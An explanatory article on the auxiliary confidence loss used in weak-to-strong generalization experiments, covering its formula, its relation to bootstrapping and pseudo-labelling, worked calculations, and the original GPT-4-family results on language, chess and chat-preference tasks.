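# The auxiliary confidence loss in weak-to-strong training, and whether theory explains its effect

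## What problem is the confidence loss meant to solve?

The auxiliary confidence loss is a training objective for large language models, used in research on weak-to-strong generalization. This research trains a large model on labels from a smaller, less accurate one and studies how far the large model can outperform the model that labelled its data. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced both the experimental setup and the loss in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). The loss adds a term that favours the large model's own confident predictions, even where they contradict the labels. On their language tasks, it raised the share of the performance gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80% when the gap between the two models was widest.

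### Three training runs and one score

A weak-to-strong experiment starts with models pretrained on a large body of general text but not yet trained on the task at hand. Researchers then fine-tune them, which means training them further on labelled examples of one task. Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family spanning seven orders of magnitude of pretraining compute. Their tasks were chess puzzles, the human preference data behind ChatGPT, and 22 public language datasets. They turned each language dataset into yes/no questions. For example, a reading question with several candidate answers becomes several items, each asking whether one candidate is correct. They balanced the yes and no answers, so guessing scores 50%.

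The experimenter first fine-tunes a small model, the weak supervisor, on true labels. Its predictions on examples outside its training set are the weak labels. Burns and colleagues split each dataset in half, trained the supervisor on one half and used it to label the other, keeping related items (such as two questions about the same passage) in the same half. The experimenter then fine-tunes a large pretrained model, the strong student, only on the weak labels. A separate copy of the large model is fine-tuned on true labels instead, and its accuracy, the strong ceiling, is an estimate of how well the large model can do the task with correct labels. All three models are tested against true answers.

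One number summarises the outcome, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student accuracy − weak accuracy) / (strong ceiling − weak accuracy)

If the weak supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the student has gained 15 of a possible 30 points, so PGR is 0.5. A student that only matches its supervisor gets 0, one that reaches the ceiling gets 1, and one that does worse than its supervisor gets a negative score. Because PGR is a ratio, it is sensitive to small changes in accuracy when the gap is small. With a supervisor at 60% and a ceiling at 64%, a single point of student accuracy changes PGR by 0.25. Computing PGR also requires true labels, which the experimenter has in the laboratory but would not have in the situation the experiment imitates.

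Later work has mostly kept this design. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) restates the same three runs and formula, and Wen, Qiu and colleagues still use PGR as their metric in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on their dataset of chat preferences and reached a PGR of at most 0.23. One of the four methods was plain training on weak labels.

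### What the student's loss measures

During training, a model adjusts its weights to make a number called the loss smaller. For yes/no tasks the usual loss is cross-entropy. Write q for the probability of "yes" in the label and p for the probability of "yes" that the student outputs. Then, with natural logarithms,

cross-entropy = −[q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)]

If the label is 0.8 and the student outputs 0.6, this comes to 0.592. Some of that amount is out of the student's reach, because a label of 0.8 is itself uncertain. Entropy measures this uncertainty. It is what the formula gives when p equals q:

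entropy = −[q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q)]

For a label of 0.8 the entropy is 0.500. It would be 0.693 for a label of 0.5, the most uncertain case, and zero for a label of exactly 0 or 1. The remainder is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the prediction lies from the label:

KL divergence = cross-entropy − entropy

Here the KL divergence is 0.592 − 0.500 = 0.092. McAllester (2023) proves in his lecture notes, *Some Information Theory*, that KL divergence is never negative, so cross-entropy cannot fall below the entropy of the label and is lowest where the prediction equals the label. KL divergence is not symmetric, and swapping the roles of 0.8 and 0.6 gives 0.105. The difference is small here, but in some of the theory it becomes a choice between two training objectives.

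The supervisor's label can be soft or hard. A soft label is the supervisor's probability, such as 0.8. A hard label keeps only the answer, 0 or 1, so 0.55 and 0.95 both become 1. Burns and colleagues trained on soft labels for the language tasks and on hard labels for chess, where the label was the supervisor's single most likely move. Soft labels show where the supervisor was unsure, but they do not correct its answers. If the correct answer is "no" and the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.55, a student that matches it exactly still answers "yes".

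The table follows one item that the supervisor gets wrong. The true answer is "no", but the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.8.

| Student's probability of "yes" | Cross-entropy with the soft label (0.8) | KL divergence from the soft label | Cross-entropy with the hard label (1) | Cross-entropy with the truth (0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.863 | 1.363 | 2.303 | 0.105 |
| 0.60 | 0.592 | 0.092 | 0.511 | 0.916 |
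| 0.80 | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.223 | 1.609 |
| 0.95 | 0.640 | 0.140 | 0.051 | 2.996 |

A student that starts at 0.10 has the right answer but a high loss against the weak label. Training on that label pulls the student up towards 0.80, or towards 1 if the label is hard. By the time it reaches 0.80, its loss against the truth has risen about fifteenfold, but nobody computes that loss during training.

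### Why plain imitation copies mistakes

Plain imitation, which Burns and colleagues call naive fine-tuning, trains the student only to match the weak labels. The result for the single item in the table also holds on average over the whole dataset. The student's average cross-entropy equals its average KL divergence from the weak labels plus the average entropy of those labels. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* that the supervisor does not change while the student trains, so the entropy is constant and minimising cross-entropy is the same as minimising KL divergence. The divergence reaches its minimum of zero when the student copies the supervisor perfectly on every input. Burns and colleagues argue that, with infinite training data, fitting the weak labels should therefore produce perfect imitation and a PGR of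 zero. The argument also requires the student to be flexible enough to reproduce the supervisor's answers, including its errors.

If the supervisor labels 60 of 100 test items correctly, a student that gets 90 right must disagree with it on at least 30. Any gain in accuracy over the supervisor requires at least as much disagreement with its labels, which the imitation loss penalises.

Some errors are easier for the student to copy than others. If 30% of the true labels are flipped at random, then among many similar items whose true answer is "yes", about 70% still carry the label 1. The prediction with the lowest loss is about 0.7, which still gives the right answer. But if a supervisor always gets a certain kind of question wrong, every similar item carries the same mistake, so the errors don't average out. Burns and colleagues tested this on a science question dataset by training simple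 classifiers on a language model's internal features. The student hardly improved on supervisors built from a subset of its own features, which it could reproduce exactly. When they replaced those supervisors' labels with randomly corrupted ones of equal accuracy, the student did substantially better than its labels.

Real supervisors fall somewhere in between, and real training stops early, which is presumably why plain imitation beat the supervisor in nearly every setting that Burns and colleagues tried. But they also saw the copying set in. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy on true answers often rose at first and then fell before it had gone through the training data once. In the simulations in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a well-pretrained student likewise beats its supervisor quickly, but with too many further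 steps its error drifts back towards the supervisor's level.

However, more data does not always hurt. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyzes linear regression on random features, where the student has more features than its teacher. In one regime, the student improves on the teacher only if the number of weak labels lies within a bounded interval. In another, the student's width must exceed a threshold, and then extra weak labels help. So the claim about infinite data is best read as applying to a student that can fully fit its supervisor. How close real language models come to that is an empirical question.

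### What the student is supposed to know already

Burns and colleagues argue that a model that can write complicated code should already have, from pretraining, some internal representation of whether code does what the user asked. If so, the supervisor only has to indicate which task is meant, and labels with many errors might be enough for that. The rules "give the correct answer" and "give the supervisor's answer" produce the same label except where the supervisor is wrong. The hope is that the first rule is more natural for a well-pretrained model, and that the student learns it before it learns the supervisor's quirks.

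Linear probing is one way to test whether a pretrained model already represents a task. The experimenter freezes the model and trains only a linear classifier on its last-layer activations. Full fine-tuning updates all the model's weights, so it can change the features themselves. Using true labels, Burns and colleagues got 72% accuracy from linear probes and 82% from full fine-tuning, averaged over a subset of the language tasks. The frozen features therefore held much of the information needed for the tasks, though not in a form that a linear classifier could fully use.

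They then fine-tuned the model on *weak* labels and trained a linear probe on the resulting features with true labels. The probe reached 78%, closing 60% of the gap between the two earlier figures, so training on flawed labels had made the correct answers easier to extract. This is decent evidence for the hope, but the final probe used true labels, which a student in the intended situation would not have. The result suggests that the features contain the information, but it leaves open how to extract it with weak labels alone.

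Pretraining quality matters in simulation too. In the experiments of *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a student that starts from a poor initialisation never outperforms its supervisor. Burns and colleagues caution that web text probably contains questions much like those in their benchmarks, so their students may have seen the tasks in nearly the same form during pretraining. Knowledge that is more latent in a model could be harder to elicit.

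The confidence loss is based on this hope. If the student's own predictions are often right where the weak label is wrong, a training objective that gives those predictions some weight should protect them from the pull shown in the table. It would protect the student's mistakes just as well, so its value depends on how much the student knows at the start.

### The human supervisor behind the weak model

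Burns and colleagues proposed this setup as a model of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Today's assistants learn largely from human ratings, which works as long as the raters can tell good output from bad, but most raters could not judge a million lines of intricate code. The experiment puts a small model in the human's place and a large one in the place of the more capable system. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) makes the same substitution. The substitution may understate how readily a student would imitate its supervisor's errors, since a future system trained extensively on human writing could find human errors far easier to predict than a GPT-4-class student finds those of a small language model.

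The argument that plain imitation ends in a copy of the supervisor assumes that the labels stay fixed while the student learns. With the confidence loss, part of the target is the student's own current answer, so the target changes during training and a perfect copy of the supervisor may no longer be the best solution. Much of the mathematics of weak-to-strong generalization nevertheless concerns a student that only fits weak labels. Yao and colleagues, for instance, prove their main guarantee for a student that minimises its divergence from those labels on top of a frozen representation, and they study the confidence term only experimentally. Such results may not apply to a student trained with the confidence loss. Which existing theories do cover that student, and can they explain its measured gain?

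## How does the confidence loss work?

Plain imitation compares the student's prediction with the weak label. The confidence loss also compares it with the answer that the student itself currently favours. For one yes/no example, Burns and colleagues define the loss as

loss = (1 − α) · CE(p, q) + α · CE(p, h)

CE(p, q) is the cross-entropy of the student's probability p against the weak label q. The student's hardened prediction, h, is 1 if p is above a threshold t and 0 otherwise. The confidence weight α ranges from 0, where the student only imitates the weak label, to 1, where it trains only on its own hardened predictions.

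### Two losses that amount to one

The formula looks like a compromise between two goals, but it is the same as ordinary training on an altered label. In the cross-entropy formula, the label only sets how much ln p and ln(1 − p) count. Collecting the terms with ln p from both halves gives a coefficient of (1 − α)q + αh. The coefficient of ln(1 − p) is one minus that. So

loss = CE(p, m), where m = (1 − α)q + αh

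Suppose the weak label gives "yes" a probability of 0.10, the student gives it 0.70, the threshold is 0.5 and α is 0.5. The hardened prediction is 1 because 0.70 is above the threshold. The cross-entropy with the weak label is 1.119, the cross-entropy with the hardened prediction is 0.357, and their average is 0.738. A single cross-entropy against the mixed target of 0.55, the average of 0.10 and 1, is also 0.738.

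Burns and colleagues point out this second form, and later work tends to use it. EleutherAI writes the loss both ways. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* gives only the mixed target, with a fixed α that it describes as usually 0.5.

The target depends on the student, so training could lower the loss by moving the target instead of the prediction. The code that Burns and colleagues released prevents this. At each step, it computes h, treats it as a constant and updates the weights using only the gradient through p. It then recomputes h from the updated student at the next step, so the target can change abruptly between steps.

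### The threshold and the share of "yes" answers

Burns and colleagues set the threshold separately for each batch (the examples the student processes in one training step) instead of fixing it at 0.5. They choose it so that exactly half of the batch counts as "yes". With their batch size of 32 on the language tasks, the 16 examples with the highest p get h = 1 and the other 16 get h = 0.

The batch threshold matters most when the student's outputs are lopsided. Suppose that early in training, every output in a batch of 32 falls between 0.55 and 0.80. A threshold of 0.5 would turn them all into "yes", and with a large α the loss would push them all further toward "yes". The batch threshold splits them in half, so an output of 0.60 might count as "no". The resulting labels depend on how the student ranks the examples, not on the absolute level of its outputs.

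Burns and colleagues acknowledge that the balancing builds a prior into training, namely that half of the answers are "yes". This is about right in their experiments because they had balanced the datasets. But balancing a dataset requires true labels, which the supervisor of a more capable system would not have.

Even when the prior is right for the dataset, it is only roughly right for each batch. If the examples arrive at random from a balanced dataset, a batch of 32 has exactly 16 true "yes" answers only about 14% of the time, and the count differs from 16 by 2.2 on average. So a student that ranked every example perfectly would still get about 7% of its hardened predictions wrong. These errors fall on the examples nearest the threshold and change from batch to batch, so they probably do little harm.

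For unbalanced datasets, Burns and colleagues recommend estimating the share of "yes" answers from the weak model's predictions. The released code does this for every batch. If the weak labels average 0.40, the top 40% of the student's outputs count as "yes". This requires no true labels, but if the supervisor answers "yes" too often, too many of the student's outputs will count as "yes" as well. EleutherAI processed one example at a time, so it had no batch to split and instead used the median of the student's last 32 predictions as the threshold.

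Burns and colleagues found that the balancing had a small or neutral effect for most pairs of models and most datasets, but significantly improved results in a few settings.

### The weight and its warm-up

Burns and colleagues set the maximum α to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for all others. At that maximum, three quarters of the training target for the largest students comes from the student's own answer. α rises linearly from 0 to its maximum over the first 20% of training. Training on the language tasks lasts two epochs (passes through the data), so there the rise takes up the first 40% of the first epoch.

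The loss has a warm-up because the student has no answers worth reinforcing when fine-tuning begins. Before fine-tuning, the experimenter replaces the model's final layer, which predicts the next piece of text, with a small classification layer that has one output per answer. In the released code, this layer's weights all start at zero, so at the first step the student outputs exactly 0.5 on every example and its hardened predictions are meaningless. During the short warm-up, the student does little more than imitate the labels, and so learns which task they refer to.

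The released code handles the warm-up differently from the paper. Its default warm-up lasts 10% of training, during which the weight is 0.5 times the fraction of training completed. The weight therefore rises only to 0.05 before jumping to 0.5. Burns and colleagues warn in the accompanying notes that the code does not use the paper's exact settings. The experiments in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* use this code with its default settings, so their confidence loss probably has the same jump.

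### Where a single example comes to rest

The next calculation is not in Burns and colleagues' paper. It follows from the formula alone and assumes the student can fit each example separately.

A classifier first produces a raw score, the logit z, and then turns it into a probability with p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). (With two outputs, z is the difference between them.) Training changes z in proportion to the slope of the loss. The slope with respect to p is (p − m)/(p(1 − p)), and the slope of p with respect to z is p(1 − p). Multiplying the two gives

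slope on the logit = p − m = (1 − α)(p − q) + α(p − h)

Training lowers z when the slope is positive and raises it when the slope is negative, so p always moves towards m. The right-hand side splits this movement into a pull towards the weak label, at 1 − α times its usual strength, and a pull towards the student's own answer. p stops changing when it equals m. But m depends on h, and h depends on which side of the threshold p is on, so p can have two stopping points.

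Take the weak label of 0.10 again, with the threshold at 0.5 and a student whose probability of "yes" is 0.70.

- With α = 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.75 = 0.775. The student's probability rises to 0.775 and stays there, and the answer remains "yes".
- With α = 0.5, the target is 0.55. The probability falls from 0.70 to 0.55 and stops, still on the "yes" side.
- With α = 0.3, the target is 0.37. On the way down the probability crosses 0.5, and the hardened prediction flips to 0. The target is now 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.07, and the student ends up agreeing with the weak label even more firmly than the supervisor does.

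The answer survives if the target for a "yes" student, (1 − α)q + α, is above 0.5. Solving for α gives the condition

α > (0.5 − q)/(1 − q)

For q = 0.10 this is 0.444. The table shows the same calculation for other weak labels, all of which favour "no".

| Weak label q | Smallest α that preserves a "yes" | "Yes" student rests at, α = 0.5 | "Yes" student rests at, α = 0.75 | "No" student rests at, α = 0.75 |
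|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.167 | 0.700 | 0.850 | 0.100 |
| 0.25 | 0.333 | 0.625 | 0.813 | 0.063 |
| 0.10 | 0.444 | 0.550 | 0.775 | 0.025 |
| 0.01 | 0.495 | 0.505 | 0.753 | 0.003 |

At α = 0.5, the student can in theory keep its answer against any soft label, but when the supervisor confidently disagrees, the target probability for that answer is barely above the 0.5 threshold, and a small disturbance would reverse it. Against a hard label of 0 for that answer, the target is exactly 0.5 and favours neither answer. At α = 0.75, the target is at least 0.75 whatever the weak label. The largest students in the original experiments used this setting, so they could in effect keep their answers even when the supervisor was certain of the opposite.

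During the warm-up, while α is still below 0.444, the target for this example is on the "no" side even if the student answers "yes". With a maximum of 0.75, α passes 0.444 after about 12% of training; with a maximum of 0.5, it takes about 18%. If the student could fit the example instantly, its answer would have flipped to "no" by then, and the growing α would reinforce the supervisor's answer. So in this simplified picture, the loss preserves a disagreement only because the student learns slowly. The student has to learn the task from the weak labels within that window, without the labels overwriting the answers it would have given on its own.

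### The loss holds right and wrong answers alike

The calculation doesn't depend on which answer is correct. Holding the student at 0.775 prevents it from copying a mistake if the correct answer to the example is "yes", but prevents it from learning a correct label if the answer is "no". The loss keeps the student on whichever side it favors when α becomes large.

On a yes/no question, when the student and supervisor disagree, exactly one of them is right. Suppose the supervisor gets 60 of 100 items right, and the student disagrees with it on 30 items when α takes effect. If the student is right on 22 of those, wrong on 8, and keeps all its answers, it finishes with 60 + 22 − 8 = 74 correct. If it is right on only 15 of the 30, it finishes with 60, no better than the supervisor. The loss therefore helps only if the student is right in more than half of the disagreements that the loss preserves.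 The formula does not guarantee this accuracy, which has to come from pretraining and the first part of fine-tuning. A theory that explains the measured gain would need to specify when the student meets this condition.

### What the calculation leaves out

A real student uses the same weights for all examples, so an update for one example also shifts the student's predictions on similar ones. An example that would settle at "yes" if trained on alone can end up at "no" because of updates for similar examples, or the reverse. Sharing weights is also how training on some examples improves answers on others, so a full account of the loss has to include it.

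Each example also contributes to only two training steps over the two epochs, which is too few for it to settle through its own updates alone. Burns and colleagues also stopped training early, based on how well the student matched the weak labels on held-out examples.

Finally, the threshold moves from batch to batch. With a general threshold t, the condition becomes α > (t − q)/(1 − q). For a weak label of 0.10, a batch threshold of 0.3 lowers the required weight from 0.444 to 0.222, while a threshold of 0.6 raises it to 0.556, above the 0.5 used for most students. The threshold used to harden the student's predictions can also differ from the one at test time, which is 0.5 because the student gives the more likely answer. With t = 0.3 and α = 0.3, for instance, the student settles at 0.37, which is treated as a "yes" in training but produces a "no" at test time.

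### Where the idea comes from

The components of the confidence loss come from earlier work on two related problems: learning when most examples have no label, and learning when some labels are wrong.

In *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization* (2004), Grandvalet and Bengio studied training with a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Their method maximises the fit to the labels minus λ times the entropy of the model's predictions on the unlabelled examples. Entropy is highest at 0.5, so this penalty pushes those predictions towards 0 or 1. They show that self-training, in which a model labels examples itself and then learns from those labels, is the special case λ = 1. They also suggest raising λ slowly to avoid poor solutions. The confidence loss's weight, α, is also raised gradually during warm-up.

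Grandvalet and Bengio explicitly assume that unlabelled examples help only if the classes are well separated, so that a boundary can run through a region with few examples. They tested this on artificial data made of two clusters in 50 dimensions. When each cluster was a class, the entropy penalty cut the average error from 14.9% to 14.1%, against 10.4% for a model that had all the labels. Then they redrew the class boundary through the middle of both clusters, so that confident predictions no longer indicated the right class. The method did no harm there, but only because they chose λ by checking against labelled data and ended up with a value close to zero, a check that isn't available in weak-to-strong training.

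Lee's *Pseudo-Label* uses hardened predictions. For each unlabelled example, Lee takes the class with the highest predicted probability and trains on it as if it were the true label. Lee describes this as equivalent in effect to entropy regularisation, with the same preference for decision boundaries in regions with little data.

Both methods use the model's own predictions only where labels are missing, so no example's target combines a label with a prediction. *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping* (Reed, Lee and colleagues, 2014) combines the two for image recognition, where labels exist but some are wrong or missing. The target for every example is a weighted average of the given label and the model's current prediction. "Soft" bootstrapping uses the prediction as a probability, and "hard" bootstrapping uses the single most likely class. Hard bootstrapping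 is the confidence loss with a different threshold rule, and for two classes the weight on the given label corresponds to 1 − α. For detecting objects in images, the paper uses a yes/no version for each location, with a fixed threshold of 0.5.

Reed and colleagues use an object-detection example to show why one might distrust a label. Suppose a picture contains two objects of the same kind, and the annotator marked only one of them. To fit the labels, the network has to learn to tell the two apart, when it should recognise both as the same kind of object. If the network's own prediction makes up part of the target, it is penalised less for detecting the unmarked object. They also warn that a learner that is too sceptical of its labels risks becoming a "delusional agent", which is the same problem as a student that holds on to its wrong answers.

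Soft bootstrapping replaces h with p, so the second half of the loss becomes CE(p, p), the entropy of the student's prediction. Reed and colleagues state this equivalence with entropy minimisation, and EleutherAI derives it for the confidence loss. It holds only if training can change the prediction and the target together. If the code treats the target as a fixed number, as the released code does with h, the student's own term contributes p − p = 0 to the slope, leaving only a weaker version of plain imitation. With a fixed target, the student's own term therefore affects the slope only if the prediction is hardened.

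Burns and colleagues cite this earlier work, along with proofs that self-training can reduce a supervisor's bias. They added the batch threshold and the weak-to-strong setting.

### Variants that did less well

Burns and colleagues also tried simpler ways to encourage confidence. One adds the term −(p − 0.5)², which is lowest when p is far from 0.5. Another uses entropy, but the formula in the paper, p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p), is lowest at p = 0.5, so its sign is the opposite of what their description requires. Both methods helped in early experiments with linear probes, but they generally did worse than the confidence loss in full fine-tuning. They also gave negative results when the training data was highly imbalanced or when the researchers left out the rebalancing.

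The slopes on the logit suggest why the simpler terms lagged. For a student at p = 0.55, the hardened term pushes towards "yes" with a strength of 0.45 per unit of weight. The entropy term pushes with about 0.05 and the squared term with about 0.025, because both slopes shrink to zero as p approaches 0.5. If either term replaces the hardened one in the same weighted mixture, with a weak label of 0.10, keeping a "yes" takes a weight of about 0.76 for entropy and 0.87 for the squared term, compared with 0.444 for the hardened term. Even at those weights, only a student that is already fairly confident keeps its "yes". This is again a calculation for a single example, so it can at most suggest an explanation.

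The product loss uses as its target the product of the student's and the supervisor's probabilities for each answer, rescaled so that they add up to 1. The target again stays fixed within a step. For a student at 0.70 and a weak label of 0.10, the products are 0.07 for "yes" and 0.27 for "no", so the target is about 0.21. Multiplying probabilities means adding logits, so a weak label below 0.5 always places the target below the student's current prediction. The student therefore never settles on "yes", but it may move toward "no" very slowly. With the same weak label and the student at p = 0.99, the target is 0.917 and the slope is 0.07, compared with 0.89 under plain imitation. The product loss therefore delays a confident student from copying weak labels it disagrees with, whereas the confidence loss can stop the copying.

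In preliminary experiments on two language tasks, the product loss consistently beat plain imitation but did poorly compared with the confidence loss. Using the geometric mean instead of the product gave no boost. This fits the math, because the geometric mean's target averages the logits of the student's prediction and the weak label. That target equals the student's prediction only when the student already matches the weak label, so training settles at the same point as plain imitation.

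EleutherAI also tested a variant called a confidence window, which uses ordinary cross-entropy with the weak labels but skips examples where the student's confidence exceeds the median confidence of the weak labels. A skipped example neither moves the student toward the weak label nor reinforces the student's own answer.

Burns and colleagues separately tried filtering by the weak *supervisor's* confidence, training the student only on the 5% to 20% of examples in each class where the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the weak labels were about 60% accurate, but no longer helped once accuracy reached 70% to 80%.

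### Why the balancing is hard to carry over to text

The description so far assumes a question with two possible answers. Setting the batch threshold requires knowing what share of the examples belongs to each answer, which is one half for two balanced classes. A language model that writes text chooses each token (a word or word fragment) from a vocabulary of many thousands. Each token in the vocabulary would need its own share, but most never appear in a given batch, and the right token depends on the sentence around it. Burns and colleagues therefore describe the balancing as practical only for classification with few classes.

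Without the balancing, one could still harden the student's prediction to its single most likely token, as Lee does with classes. Burns and colleagues suggest that the product loss might extend to generative tasks because it needs no information about the other examples in the batch, but it was clearly weaker than the confidence loss in their tests.

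## What did the original experiments find?

A student benefits from keeping its own answers only if it is right in more than half of the disagreements that remain after training. In 2023, Burns and colleagues ran the first tests of whether real language models meet this condition, using OpenAI's models at the time.

### Models, data and tuning

The students and supervisors were all base models, which OpenAI had pretrained on text but not yet trained to follow instructions. They shared GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data and differed mainly in scale, with GPT-4 the largest. A "GPT-2-level" supervisor is a model from this family with roughly GPT-2's ability. None of the smaller models is the released GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5.

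The 22 language datasets cover varied questions, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, whether an excuse is valid, or whether an answer fits a news passage. If one answer made up more than 55% of a dataset, the researchers dropped items at random until "yes" and "no" were equally common. Their plots label the datasets with numbers instead of names, for confidentiality, so readers can see which datasets the loss did badly on but not what kind of question those datasets contain.

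Early stopping on the weak labels partly counteracts the confidence loss, because it favours versions of the student that agree with the supervisor. The researchers chose their methods' settings on smaller models and 8 of the 22 datasets, holding out GPT-4 and the other 14 datasets. They acknowledge checking results against true labels many times during development, so holding out GPT-4 is important. They say the gain with the largest student does not come from settings fitted to that student.

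The other two tasks used somewhat different training conditions.

| | Language tasks | Chess puzzles | Chat preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Yes or no | Best next move | Which of two replies did a person prefer? |
| Weak label | Probability | Single move | Probability |
| Training | 2 epochs, batches of 32 | 5 epochs, batches of 32 | 1 epoch, batches of 220 |
| Early stopping | On weak labels | None | None |
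| PGR under plain imitation | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 40% for some small gaps | About 10%, almost never above 20% |
| Best method reported | Confidence loss | Bootstrapping through intermediate models | Unsupervised fine-tuning on the conversations |

### The gain on the language tasks

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, plain imitation recovered a median of about 25% of the performance gap across the 22 datasets. The confidence loss raised this to nearly 80%. If the supervisor scored 60% and the ceiling were 90%, the student's score would rise from 67.5% to about 84%. On many datasets the student nearly reached its ceiling, even with the smallest supervisors.

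The size of the improvement depends on the baseline, and the paper gives two. According to its introduction, GPT-4 typically recovers about half of the performance gap when it imitates a GPT-2-level model, and nearly 80% with the confidence loss. Burns and colleagues kept both baselines in the 2024 conference version. The baselines probably differ because "GPT-2-level" includes supervisors somewhat larger than the smallest in the series, and plain imitation does better with better supervisors. If so, the loss adds about 55 points of PGR when the gap between supervisor and student is widest, and about 30 points when it is slightly narrower. Both effects are large, but later researchers tend to quote the larger figure.

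Burns and colleagues describe the resulting student's absolute performance as close to GPT-3.5 level in the paper's abstract. In OpenAI's announcement, they place it a little more cautiously, between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

Burns and colleagues also compared fine-tuning with prompting on seven of the datasets, putting five labelled examples into the prompt and leaving the model's weights unchanged. On many of the tasks, the largest models did nearly as well when prompted with correct labels as when fine-tuned on them. With weak labels, prompting did poorly for smaller students but matched or beat plain imitation for the largest ones. Fine-tuning with the confidence loss still generally did better than prompting with weak labels.

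The largest students already had most of the knowledge they needed, since five correct examples were often enough to bring it out. Such a student could therefore do better than the 25% PGR it reached under plain imitation. Much of the shortfall must come from training on the weak labels, so a method could show a large gain just by reducing that damage.

The loss had first shown promise with linear probes on frozen features, which the researchers used to try out ideas quickly. Plain imitation behaved qualitatively the same with probes as with full fine-tuning, though full fine-tuning gave better results. The researchers report the 80% figure only for full fine-tuning, while much of the theory assumes frozen features.

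### Students and tasks that it did not help

The loss did slightly worse than plain imitation for smaller students and made little difference when supervisor and student were close in size. This fits the condition on disagreements, because a student about as accurate as its supervisor is right in only about half of the cases where they differ, so it gains nothing by keeping its own answers. The mixed target also gives less weight to the weak labels, which such a student still needs to learn the task.

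The largest students knew more, but they also trained with a higher confidence weight, 0.75 instead of 0.5, and Burns and colleagues give no reason for the difference. The steep rise in benefit at the largest sizes may therefore come from the students' greater knowledge, the higher weight, or both. The paper does not include runs that vary the weight at a fixed student size, which would separate the two effects.

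The loss also failed to help, or did harm, on datasets where larger models do worse even when trained on true labels. The larger model has no advantage there for the loss to preserve. PGR also becomes hard to interpret on these datasets. If the supervisor scores 80%, the ceiling 78% and the student 79%, PGR is 0.5 even though the student is worse than its supervisor.

On chess puzzles, PGR under plain imitation was lower for larger students, the opposite of the pattern on the language tasks. Some students trained on moves from a much weaker model did worse than the same model without fine-tuning. GPT-4's pretraining data included games by players rated 1800 or higher, so the students had already learned a good deal of chess, and training on weak moves apparently overwrote some of it.

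Bootstrapping worked best on chess. A small model labels puzzles to train a slightly larger one, which then labels new puzzles to train an even larger one. The researchers used two intermediate sizes between the weakest and the strongest model, with 50,000 new puzzles at each step. In preliminary tests, the same procedure gave only small improvements on the language tasks and none on chat preferences. They report no chess result for the confidence loss. Its batch balancing requires questions with few possible answers.

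That obstacle does not apply to chat preferences, where each item is a choice between two replies, but Burns and colleagues write in the announcement that the loss "still doesn't work" on this data. A likely reason is that the students' own answers were too often wrong to be worth protecting from the weak labels. The accuracies Burns and colleagues plot for this task, including those of models trained on true labels, range from roughly 60% to 72%. A model that gets three in ten comparisons wrong after training on true labels will also get many wrong when it trains on weak ones.

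The method that did help on preferences changes the student's representations before it sees any weak labels. The researchers first fine-tuned the student to predict the text of all the conversations, with both good and bad replies, without using the preference labels. This raised PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points, even against a ceiling model fine-tuned the same way. When they also stopped training at the best point according to true labels, PGR reached 30% to 40%. Some of the replies came from humans or stronger models, so the student may have learned something from the extra text that a weak supervisor could not have provided.

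### Overfitting to the supervisor

Burns and colleagues measured how much performance a large student loses by training past its early peak. They compared the student they would normally keep with the version that scored best on the true test labels at any point in training. They call selecting that version "cheating", because someone supervising a more capable system would not have those labels.

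Across all pairs of models on the language tasks, stopping training at the point of highest test accuracy gave a median PGR about 15 points higher than training to the end, and about 10 points higher than using the weak labels to choose when to stop. For large gaps between the models, the advantage over using the weak labels was 15 points under plain imitation but only about 5 points with the confidence loss. Part of that 5-point advantage is probably noise, because test accuracy fluctuates during training and the highest of many noisy measurements tends to overstate the true best, as the researchers point out.

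The loss therefore made the choice of stopping point matter much less. But late overfitting can explain only part of the gain. At the widest gap, plain imitation had a PGR of about 25%. Adding the 15 points from perfect stopping would bring it to about 40%, half of what the confidence loss reached without true labels. The sum is rough because the two figures summarize different sets of model pairs, but a 40-point difference is too large to be explained by that.

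So the loss did more than hold the student at a peak that it would otherwise have passed. The weak labels may change the student's answers from the first step, so that a student that only imitates them has already lost many correct answers by its peak. Another possibility is that the student's own answers act as additional training data. If most of its confident answers are right, training on them could improve its answers to similar questions where it was unsure. Self-training is supposed to work this way, and a theory of the confidence loss would have to explain this improvement as well as the protection of existing answers. The stopping experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations.

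### Which answers the student stopped repeating

Agreement, the share of test items on which student and supervisor give the same answer, is a more direct measure of copying. Burns and colleagues measured it separately on items that the supervisor got right and items that it got wrong. Write w for the supervisor's accuracy, a for the share of its correct answers that the student repeats, and b for the share of its mistakes that the student repeats. On a yes/no question, a student that departs from a mistake is automatically right, so

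student accuracy = w·a + (1 − w)·(1 − b)

agreement = w·a + (1 − w)·b

Under plain imitation, agreement was consistently high and often noticeably above the supervisor's accuracy, which can only happen if the student repeats more wrong answers than it drops correct ones. The confidence loss lowered agreement significantly, mainly by lowering b, the share of the supervisor's mistakes that the student repeats. For example, if a supervisor is 60% accurate on a task with two possible answers, and the student repeats 90% of its correct answers and 80% of its mistakes, the student's accuracy is 62% and agreement is 86%. If b falls to 40%, accuracy rises to 78% and agreement falls to 70%.

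In a few settings where the loss worked best, agreement fell below the student's accuracy, as in the second half of this example. Accuracy minus agreement is (1 − w)(1 − 2b), which is positive exactly when b is below one half. So in those settings the student repeated fewer than half of its supervisor's mistakes.

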